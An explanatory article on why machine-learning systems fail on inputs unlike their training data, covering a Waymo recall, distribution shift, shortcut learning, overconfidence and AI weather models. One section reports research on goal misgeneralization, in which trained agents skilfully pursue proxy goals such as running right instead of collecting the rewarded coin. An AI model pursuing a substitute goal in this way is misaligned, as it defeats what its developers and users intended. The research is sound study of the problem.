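# How AI systems fail on events outside their training, and who must repair them

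## What does it mean for an event to lie outside a system's training?

Developers build a machine-learning model by fitting a computer program to past cases instead of writing rules for its behaviour. Such models now drive taxis, forecast storms and read medical scans. They usually work well on cases like those they were trained on, but they can fail on others. Engineers call an input *out-of-distribution* when the source of the training cases would never or almost never produce it. Research on such inputs covers the failure, whether anyone notices it, and who repairs the model.

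On 11 December 2023, in Phoenix, Arizona, two driverless cars operated by the robotaxi company Waymo hit the same pickup while a tow truck was pulling it backwards down a road. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, the tow truck was improperly driving straight ahead in the shared turning lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane on the right. The first Waymo car came up from behind in that lane, and its front left side touched the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later the second Waymo car hit the pickup, which was still across more than one lane. Both contacts happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) adds that neither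 car had riders aboard.

A pickup towed backwards has its steerable front wheels at the rear, and if those wheels are turned, the truck travels at a steady angle to its direction of motion instead of lining up behind the tow truck. According to the filing, Waymo's software "may have incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". Most vehicles move roughly in the direction they point, so a predictor fitted to ordinary traffic could easily go wrong here, though Waymo did not describe the path its software had predicted.

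Waymo did not report a cause either, and the form's entry for it is "NR", for "not reported". Waymo's *Behind the Innovation* (2024) lists predicting the behaviour of other road users among the company's uses of machine learning. Waymo (2020) had earlier explained that it uses machine learning for this because driving patterns vary from place to place and people break the rules. The fault was therefore probably in a learned component, but the public record does not establish this.

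Waymo's engineers wrote an update and installed it across the fleet between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. The company first discussed the collisions with NHTSA on 15 December and did so four more times. On 7 February 2024, its Safety Board decided that a formal report was needed (the filing says "2/7/2023", evidently by mistake). NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), a letter of 14 February, acknowledged a recall of 444 driving systems and demanded an amended report, which Waymo submitted two days later. Waymo owned every affected vehicle and had already updated them all, so the recall was a public notice of a completed repair.

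The case raises three questions that recur throughout the subject. Why did the car misjudge the truck? Why had the second car learned nothing from the first, when one company ran both? Who changed the software, and under what obligation? Answering them requires defining some terms, starting with training.

### Training and the assumption behind it

To train a model, developers collect pairs of an input x and a correct answer y. For a traffic predictor, x might be a vehicle's shape and recent track, and y its position two seconds later. The model is a function f containing a large set of adjustable numbers, its *weights*. Training changes the weights a little at a time so as to reduce the average error over the n collected pairs,

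(1/n) Σ l(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where l measures how bad a prediction is given the right answer. When training stops, the weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use.

Developers want a low error on future cases. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the average error over the sample estimates the expected error over the entire population of cases, which nobody can collect. The estimate is good if the sample and the future cases both come from the same distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of meeting each pair. Developers usually take this for granted. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the "closed-world assumption".

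When the assumption holds, about 15,000 fresh test cases are enough, by the textbook's calculation, to estimate a classifier's error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, whatever the task. But the guarantee covers only the population the test cases came from, so testing on summer traffic doesn't guarantee the error rate in January.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose that from tomorrow every animal now called a cat counts as a dog, and vice versa. The photographs would look the same, so no method that uses only photographs could detect the change. Learning is impossible unless something links past cases to future ones, and the practical question is how much of that link remains.

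### How the cases can shift

The *training distribution* is the range of cases, with their relative frequencies, from which developers drew the training data. A *distribution shift* is any difference between those cases and the ones a model receives in use. Here p_S denotes probabilities in training and p_T denotes probabilities in use. The joint probability p(x, y) of an input x and an answer y equals p(x) times p(y|x), the chance of the input times the chance of the answer given that input. It also equals p(y) times p(x|y). Different kinds of shift change different factors.

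In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes (p_S(x) ≠ p_T(x)) while the right answer to each input stays the same (p_S(y|x) = p_T(y|x)). Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. To use invented numbers, suppose 90% of the training images show daylight and 10% darkness, and the model errs on 2% of day images and 20% of night images. Its overall error on that mix is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If the operator then runs it at night half the time, the error rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%, even though the model and its error rate on each kind of image are unchanged.

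A standard correction is to retrain with each example weighted by p_T(x)/p_S(x), which here means counting every night image 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and every day image about 0.56 times. If the training data contained no night images, the formula would divide by zero, and developers would have no night examples to give more weight to.

In *label shift*, by contrast, the frequency of the answers changes, but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same: p_S(y) ≠ p_T(y), but p_S(x|y) = p_T(x|y). The textbook's example is a disease that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. Suppose 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have a cough, and one person in ten is sick. Of 100 people, 9 are sick and coughing and 9 are healthy and coughing, so someone with a cough has a 50% chance of being sick. If an epidemic makes half the population sick, those counts become 45 and 5,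 and the chance rises to 90%, but a model whose weights were fixed before the epidemic still gives 50%.

In *concept shift*, the right answer to a given input changes, so that p_S(y|x) ≠ p_T(y|x), even if p(x) stays the same. Changes to the diagnostic criteria for mental illness sometimes cause this. Suppose 100 patients fill in a questionnaire and 20 score exactly 5. If the profession then lowers the threshold for diagnosis from 6 to 5, a model that was right about all 100 becomes wrong about those 20, although neither the patients nor their scores have changed.

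An input may belong to a class for which the model has no label. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a fox shown to a classifier whose only categories are cat and dog. No setting of the weights would let this classifier label the fox correctly, because "fox" is not one of its outputs. Tamang and colleagues group this case with concept shift under the name "semantic shift", while Hodge and colleagues treat a new class as a form of label shift. It is easier to treat new classes as a separate problem, because they need a different remedy, which is for someone to add a category.

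The Phoenix pickup looks most like covariate shift. The input was unusual, but a truck dragged with its wheels turned moves the same way anywhere, and the label "vehicle" still fits it.

### Rare, absent, unplanned or mishandled

People describe many different failures as "something the system had never seen". Often that is untrue, and sometimes nobody knows.

An event can be rare and still be in the data. Waymo's researchers searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for difficult scenes such as furniture in the road, special vehicles and complicated construction zones (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *WOD-E2E*). Automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept some 30% of that, or roughly 0.03% of the total. At that rate, a motorist who drives 10,000 miles a year would cover about three such miles. This one batch of fleet logs contained about 2,000, and the researchers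 built a public dataset of 4,021 scenes by this kind of search. The 0.03% figure depends on their criteria for a hard scene, so it leaves out kinds of events they did not think to look for.

Other events are missing from the data altogether. The developers may never have driven where the event occurs, or may have found it too dangerous or expensive to record. Unlike rare events, these have no examples for the weighting formula to amplify.

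Whether the designers planned for an event is a separate question from whether the training data contains it. Designers state their plans partly as an *operating domain*, the conditions in which a system is approved to work. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside its operating domain, and the designers left it out on purpose. Plans and data don't always match. Logs record whatever passes the cameras, so they may contain events that no engineer listed. Engineers can also foresee an event and still ship software that handles it badly. Flooded roads are an obvious hazard, yet they were the subject of a Waymo recall, recorded in NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

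A model can also make mistakes on the kinds of input it was trained on. In the traffic-sign example, it may fail to recognise a sign that was in its training images, because the developers tuned the training for the best overall score, which can leave the model weak on individual signs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call these "in-distribution errors" and show how common they can be. Their classifier for small photographs of animals and vehicles was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images, so it was wrong on about 6% of pictures from the same source as its training set. When the researchers brightened the images by a factor of two, accuracy fell to 80.4%, and at factors of three and four it fell to 55.2% and 37.9%.

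Those numbers show that a model can be right about unfamiliar inputs. At double brightness the images are clearly unlike the training images, but the classifier still gets four in five right. Guérin and colleagues argue that the set of inputs a model handles correctly, which they call its scope, overlaps with the training distribution but is not identical to it. They also point out that the figures don't show the brightness at which an image stops being in-distribution, so somebody has to pick a threshold.

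From the record, we can say only that the encounter with the towed pickup was rare, not that it lay outside the system's training. Waymo called such an encounter "exceptionally rare" but has not disclosed whether its training data included any trucks towed at an odd angle, so we can't tell whether the system failed to learn from such examples or Waymo failed to collect them. Multiplying two small probabilities would also understate the chance of the second collision following the first. Both cars met the same tow truck, and an unusual vehicle crossing a district full of robotaxis can meet several of them in one trip.

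### New by which description?

Whether an event lies outside a system's training depends on how the data are described. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran over 700 tests in which they removed a whole group of materials from the training data and asked models to predict that group's properties. In one series they removed every compound containing a given chemical element. The test compounds were new by any ordinary description, yet on one large database the best-known of their neural networks scored above 0.95 in 85% of these tests, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

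To find out why, the researchers located each compound in the model's internal representation, the numbers into which the network converts its input, and measured how densely the training compounds clustered around it. When they left magnesium out of training, 76% of magnesium compounds still fell in regions the training data covered well. When they left out oxygen, 87% of oxygen compounds fell outside such regions, and predictions for that 87% were nearly worthless. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish *statistically* out-of-distribution data, in which some attribute differs in frequency from the training set, from *representationally* out-of-distribution data, which lie in a region the training data do not reach. The measure is imperfect because the boundary depends on a chosen density threshold, and density was only loosely related to the size of individual errors.

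How developers encode the input affects what counts as new. Most of the models in the study represented an element by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so an element missing from training still fell between elements the models had seen. A language model that read the chemical symbols as text did worst in most of the missing-element tests. Li and colleagues suspect that it had no way to relate the unknown symbol to elements it had seen. If developers encode photographs as raw pixels, practically every new photograph lies outside the region that the training photographs span. Guérin and colleagues cite that result, by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), as a reason to distrust any sharp line between inputs inside and outside a system's training.

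For vehicles, the most important thing to know about the training data is where it was collected. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a program to locate cars in laser scans, using data from around Karlsruhe. It scored 11.9% on the easiest cases in Waymo's scans from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco, while the same program trained on Waymo's own data scored 85.3%. The detectors are old now, but the diagnosis is still useful. The main problem was the difference in car size between the two countries. Germany's best-selling car was a Volkswagen Golf about four metres long, and America's was a Ford pickup about five metres long.

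This could lower the scores so much because the rule counted a detection only if the predicted box and the true box shared more than 70% of their combined volume. Suppose the program finds a five-metre truck but draws a box inside it that is four metres long and 10% too small in width and height. The overlap is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%, so the truck counts as missed.

So a large pickup is new to a dataset from Karlsruhe but common in Phoenix. This kind of novelty is more hopeful than the fox, because the missing examples exist elsewhere, and a model might cope by using similar events from other places (weather researchers call this translocation). Here the researchers adjusted the German data to the average size of American cars, which is available from sales records, so they needed no new scans. They report a gain of 41.4 percentage points in the easy cases.

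## Why do learned models go wrong on unfamiliar inputs, and why so confidently?

Several rules can fit the training cases equally well and still give different answers on other cases. This explains many of the failures described below, though not all. For example, a predictor that relies on a vehicle's heading and one that relies on its recent motion would score about equally well on most driving logs, because vehicles usually move in the direction they face. A pickup towed backwards, as in Phoenix, is one of the few cases where their predictions would differ.

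### Many rules fit the same data

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass the disease on, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so forecasters can estimate only that difference from the case counts. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 days (0.3 − 0.1) and when β is 0.7 and D is 2 days (0.7 − 0.5). Both pairs fit the early counts, but the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak of the first epidemic, and under 5% at the peak of the second.

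D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models with equally good test scores. To look for this in neural networks, they trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection, and varied only the last stage of its training. They then tested every network on distorted ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of crowdsourced photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

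| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 networks | 30 BiT networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary pictures, but their accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict which network would handle the distortions best. On average, two of these networks disagreed on the labels for 16% of the ImageNet pictures and 51% of the ObjectNet pictures.

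Identically trained networks fail in different ways, which shows that chance determined part of their behaviour. A mismatch between the training data and the task can't be the only cause, because it would make them all fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in a medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They compared ten versions that differed only in the random starting point of their final training. The versions' accuracy varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

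A speech recogniser behaved similarly in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026). The researchers trained the model Granite-Speech-2B further on 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings, using six different random seeds. All six runs started from the same released weights, so the seed could affect little beyond the order of the recordings and which units were randomly switched off during training. On fresh audiobook recordings, the share of words the runs got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a public collection of speech in many accents, it differed by 8.57 points. The run with the best audiobook score did worst on Common Voice, so a developer who chose a run by the usual test on fresh audiobook recordings would have picked the wrong one.

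### Cues that hold only in training

Some rules that fit a training set rely on cues the designers didn't intend the model to use. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call these rules *shortcuts* in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Shortcuts work on test cases from the same source as the training data but fail on others. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every training star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing. It had learned to use location, which distinguished the training pictures as well as shape did.

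Medical models learn shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that worked at the hospitals that supplied its training X-rays but did surprisingly badly elsewhere. It had learned to recognise each hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there.

In the star example, nothing in the data favours location over shape. In other cases, a cue carries extra information, and a model that ignored it would score worse in training. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink around lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. The ink records a doctor's judgement, which may rest on things the photograph doesn't show. More photographs of the same kind would only confirm that ink predicts cancer, but a classifier meant to help with diagnosis has to work before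 anyone has marked the lesion.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, measured how current robot models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, can rely on the camera viewpoint instead of the instruction. They trained the models on two simulated tasks in which a robot arm must pick up a bowl from one of two positions. The camera viewpoint differed between the tasks, so either the viewpoint or the instruction was enough to identify the right bowl. For the test, they paired each instruction with the other task's viewpoint. A model called π0 succeeded in 70% of trials with the original pairings and in none with the swapped ones. In 99% of the swapped trials, it went for the bowl that matched the viewpoint rather than the one named in the instruction.

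The dataset alone does not determine whether a model takes this shortcut. A smaller model, SmolVLA, was trained on the same demonstrations and never followed the viewpoint, though it completed only 10% of the swapped trials. When Gerigk and colleagues replaced the part of SmolVLA that processes images and text with an earlier version, the modified model took the shortcut 45% of the time. To find out why, they blocked information from the image or the instruction at one layer at a time. In the early layers, the image pushed the planned movement towards the wrong bowl in every model they examined. SmolVLA's later layers used the instruction to correct this, while in π0 the correction was weak or went the wrong way.

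Models can also rely on cues that people generally don't notice, unlike a camera angle. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied the traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. Photographs of the same subject often come from similar equipment, such as long lenses for football, so these traces help predict the subject. The researchers recompressed ImageNet with 22 settings and linked each class to one setting, loosely in some training sets and tightly in others. As the link tightened, the resulting models did worse on the original test pictures but better on test pictures compressed with the same link between class and setting. An ordinary test set with that link would have hidden the models' reliance on compression traces.

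*PragMatch* (2026) cites a finding by Chi and colleagues (2025) that models which accept both images and text scored above chance on questions about diagrams even after the researchers removed the diagrams.

### A bound on the error

A theorem by Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues, published in 2010 in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, limits how much worse a model can get when the cases change:

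ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ.

Here h is the trained model, one rule in the class of all rules that different choices of weights could produce. Its error rate is ε_S(h) on cases like the training cases and ε_T(h) on the new cases. Designers can estimate ε_S(h) with an ordinary test set.

The quantity d is the divergence between the old and the new inputs. Two rules in the class may disagree more often on one set of inputs than on the other, and ½d is the largest such difference in disagreement rates over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of old error and new error that any single rule in the class achieves.

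The proof is short. Let g be the rule that achieves λ.

1. If h is wrong about a new case, then either g is wrong about it too or the two rules disagree. So h's new error is at most g's new error plus their rate of disagreement on new cases.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d above their rate of disagreement on old cases.
3. When h and g disagree on an old case, at least one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement there is therefore at most the sum of their old errors.

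These add up to h's error on old cases, plus ½d, plus λ, which is the sum of g's two errors. For example, if a model has a 4% error on old cases, ½d is 10 points and λ is 2 points, its error on new cases is at most 16%.

Checking whether two rules disagree takes no labels, so developers can learn something about d from unlabelled inputs. On average, two of the ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet pictures of the 113 kinds of object that also appear in ObjectNet, and on 50.9% of the ObjectNet pictures. For a class that includes those networks, ½d is therefore at least 26 percentage points.

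By contrast, λ depends on the right answers to the new cases. In the earlier example of cats and dogs swapping names overnight, the photographs stay the same, so d is zero. But any rule that labelled a photograph correctly yesterday gets it wrong today, so every rule's two errors add up to 100%, and λ is therefore 100%. A model with 1% error yesterday has 99% error today, and the bound allows up to 101%. Someone who adapts a model using only unlabelled data therefore has to assume that λ is small.

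The theorem still holds for the largest current models, but it is less informative for their developers. A very flexible class may contain two rules that agree on every old input and disagree on every new one. Then ½d is 1, and the bound allows any error. Zhao (2026) also warns, in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, that guarantees that must cover a whole class of rules can be correct but numerically loose for networks that fit their training data exactly.

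### Why confidence can grow with distance

A wrong answer would do less harm if it came with low confidence. Most classifiers produce a score for each class and turn the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. With two classes, the confidence in the leading one is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the leading score minus the other.

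Suppose the input is a single number x, the training cases lie between −1 and 1, and training has produced the scores x and −x. For positive x, the gap between the scores is 2x. The confidence is 0.5 at x = 0, on the border between the classes, and 0.88 at x = 1, on the edge of the training data. At x = 5, far outside that data, it is 0.99995. The confidence depends on the input's distance from the border between the classes, regardless of its distance from the training data.

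Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of neural networks becomes highly confident on inputs far from the training data. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it moves away from zero in a straight line. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. There, each score changes at a constant rate, and unless two classes tie for the fastest rate, the gap between the leading class and the others grows without limit. The network's confidence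 therefore approaches 100% for almost every starting input.

Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common adjustment, slows the growth but doesn't stop it. Hein and colleagues also showed that confidence does fall far from the training cases in radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from those cases. It drops to about one over the number of classes.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues point out, because pixels have a maximum brightness and a photograph therefore cannot be scaled up forever. It also does not cover the transformers behind today's language models, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear. But the researchers also measured confidence on real images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten classes of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test pictures and labelled about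 91% of them correctly. On photographs of house numbers, for which every available label was wrong, its average confidence was still 80.0%.

They then trained a network to give low confidence on random noise. Its average confidence fell to 26.3% on house numbers, which looked nothing like the training images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of other everyday objects that resembled the training images, it stayed at 76.4%, the same as without the extra training.

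More recent evidence on classifiers is thinner but supports the same conclusion. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in a set of university lecture notes titled *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, states that most models in practical use have no way to answer "I don't know". One experiment in the notes tests a network trained on handwritten digits with pictures of clothing. Although the network uses a method designed to express uncertainty, it still reports very little uncertainty for some of the clothes.

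People sometimes ask a language model the same question repeatedly and treat disagreement between its answers as a warning. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding models wrote ten programs for each of many tasks with incomplete descriptions. For 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks from one collection, depending on the model and the benchmark, all ten programs behaved identically, so comparing them gave no sign that anything was missing. This is only indirect evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because the difficulty in these tasks came from vague requests.

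### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A robot in an unfamiliar scene may freeze or flail, which an onlooker can see is wrong, or it may skilfully pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied the second kind of failure in agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect a reward. They call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but acts as if it were pursuing something other than the reward it trained on.

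The main experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

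The agent could also have been heading for the end wall, so the researchers built levels with a wall it could pass through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the part of the system that estimates expected reward gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, whether or not a coin was there. Training had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin in the same system, moving right and being near the wall.

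The success rate can hide this failure, because an agent running right will often touch the coin by accident. A repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels. With the coin in random places, the agent still got it in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding hazards.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases. The reward during training had been correct, but it was consistent with seeking either the colour or the shape. In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where keys were scarce. When the researchers made keys plentiful, it took detours to collect them all before opening the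 last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

To tell this failure apart from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues propose using an agent's path to calculate the probability that it was heading for some goal rather than following an arbitrary set of moves. In a small grid world, this probability was 0.9999 for an agent that reliably walked to the wrong square and 0.07 for one that got stuck. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

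These games are simple and the agents are small by current standards, but robot models from 2026 show the same pattern in a more practical setting. In one of Gerigk and colleagues' tests on a physical robot, a version of SmolVLA learned to put a green cup on the right and a purple cup on the left, with a blue towel in the background only for the purple cup. It followed its instructions in every trial with those pairings. When the instruction conflicted with the cup and background, it attempted the wrong task every time.

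### How far more data helps

There is good evidence that larger models trained on larger and more varied data make fewer such mistakes. BiT, which had a much bigger pretraining set than ResNet-50, classified 55.5% of pixelated pictures correctly, against ResNet-50's 19.7%. When Ginjala and colleagues trained on a smaller set of speech data, changing the seed affected 23 of 30 measures of fairness between groups of speakers more than changing how tightly the model compressed the audio did. After they more than doubled the data, to 960 hours, and added more difficult recordings, this was true of only 6 measures. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of large language models trained from different seeds grew more alike again late in training, while those of small ones never did.

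Variety in the training data matters more than the amount. When Ginjala and colleagues went from 100 to 460 hours of the same clean kind of speech, the differences between models trained with different random seeds grew by a factor of 1.37. Stojnić and colleagues found that compression settings were more strongly linked to subject matter in ImageNet-21k than in the smaller, more commonly used ImageNet, and that models trained on ImageNet-21k relied more on the invisible traces of compression. Even the BiT networks, which shared the same pretraining, differed more from one another on pictures with altered contrast than the ResNet-50 networks did. Fehlauer and colleagues found that language models converge less reliably on rare words than on common ones, so scale helps least when there are few examples.

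Overconfidence is partly a separate problem, since Hein and colleagues' theorem holds however much data a ReLU network is trained on. With CIFAR-10, they typically had to multiply random noise by about 8 before an ordinary network became 99.9% confident in a label. Their special training raised that factor to about 45 but did not eliminate the overconfidence.

A model stops relying on a false cue when its training data includes enough cases where the cue leads to the wrong answer. A small number can be enough. Langosco and colleagues found that agents sought the coin far more often when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported another replication, in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, however, agents kept heading for the usual corner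 until the researchers had spread the reward over a fairly large area. The researchers knew which cue to vary because they had fixed the coin's position. The developers of a driverless taxi or a medical scanner may not find out which cue their model relies on until it fails on an unfamiliar case.

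## Do learned systems always fail on events without precedent?

Learned systems sometimes handle unprecedented events well. Weather forecasting is the best field for finding out when, because most AI weather models learn from one public dataset, ERA5. Researchers can check whether a storm or a hot day exceeds everything in that dataset, whereas outsiders can't check whether Waymo's training data included a pickup towed at an angle. Researchers can also delete the strongest storms from the data, train a model on the rest and test how well it forecasts a strong one.

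ERA5 is a reconstruction of past global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physics simulation. An AI model trained on ERA5 typically uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input extends the forecast to about ten days. Conventional forecasts come from physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion of the air. Those equations apply to storms of any strength, but a pattern learned from forty years of weather may not hold for storms stronger than those in the record. AI models now often beat physics-based ones on average accuracy, but how well they predict extremes remains an open question.

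### Deleting the strongest storms

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, could forecast the most violent tropical cyclones when its training data contained none. The researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which falls as the storm intensifies. They deleted every moment in the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the top three grades on the hurricane scale.

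As a control, they made a training set of the same size by deleting other moments at random and keeping the strong storms. In two further sets, they deleted strong storms only from the Western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each reduced set and five on the full data, 25 in all. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, which corresponds roughly to Category 5.

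The networks trained on the full data forecast these storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. The networks trained without strong storms failed to predict their intensity. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles an hour in a day. In nearly all forecasts from the full-data networks, its pressure fell below 970 hPa. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and then recovered very slowly. Its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, so these networks forecast a moderate Category 3 storm.

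The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, these networks had some skill for the first day. Then the predicted strengthening slowed sharply, and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began a day after the storm reached 988 hPa, the storm was already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, and the networks predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

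The usual accuracy scores did not reveal the failure, because the networks trained without strong storms predicted cyclone tracks, weaker cyclones and global weather about as well as the others. The control networks did well on the Category 5 storms, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure.

The training data still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, so low pressure itself was not new to the networks either. But those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. Wind and pressure are therefore related differently in the two kinds of storm, and the examples from outside the tropics did not help the networks with tropical cyclones.

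Training on strong storms from other oceans did help. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms still predicted that every Category 5 storm there would intensify, and for many of them predicted pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. Networks trained without strong North Atlantic storms also did much better in that ocean than networks trained without any strong storms. Sun and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because the inputs indirectly reveal location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

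The experiment covers one model and one kind of weather. The researchers chose FourCastNet because it takes relatively little computing to train, though each network still took about seven days on four high-end processors. They expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness, since most of them learn similarly, but the experiment does not test this. It also gives little support for the idea that adding physical laws would be enough to fix the weakness. The full-data networks forecast the storm's intensity well even though they got the balance between wind and pressure wrong near its centre.

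### Borrowing from other places

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) contrasts *translocation*, the use of similar events from elsewhere, with *extrapolation* from weaker events to stronger ones. The paper examines the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024, killing five people and costing insurers about $3 billion. In ERA5, a 100-kilometre-wide square around the city received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, compared with a 12-hour maximum of 33 mm from 1979 to 2020.

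Two AI models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, predicted a peak of more than 50 mm of rain five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the time and place right but predicted only about 25 mm. The case shows that AI models can predict far more rain for a place than their training data contain. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well, so the case isn't evidence that AI models are better.

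The storm was of a common type, and the training data included many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with at least as much rain. To test whether GraphCast had relied on them, the researchers trained it further on data that capped the rain from similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm in 12 hours but left Dubai's own history unchanged. After this training, the model still predicted the right pattern of winds and pressure, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 mm. Its global accuracy on 72 other dates in 2024 hardly changed.

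This is good evidence that GraphCast uses what it learned about rain in other places to forecast rain in Dubai. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because the researchers replaced the heavy rain with false examples instead of just removing it. In those examples, very moist storms dropped only 30 mm, which could have taught the model an upper limit on rainfall. Deleting the storms and training from scratch would be a cleaner test, but the researchers judged that it would take too much computation for a model of this size.

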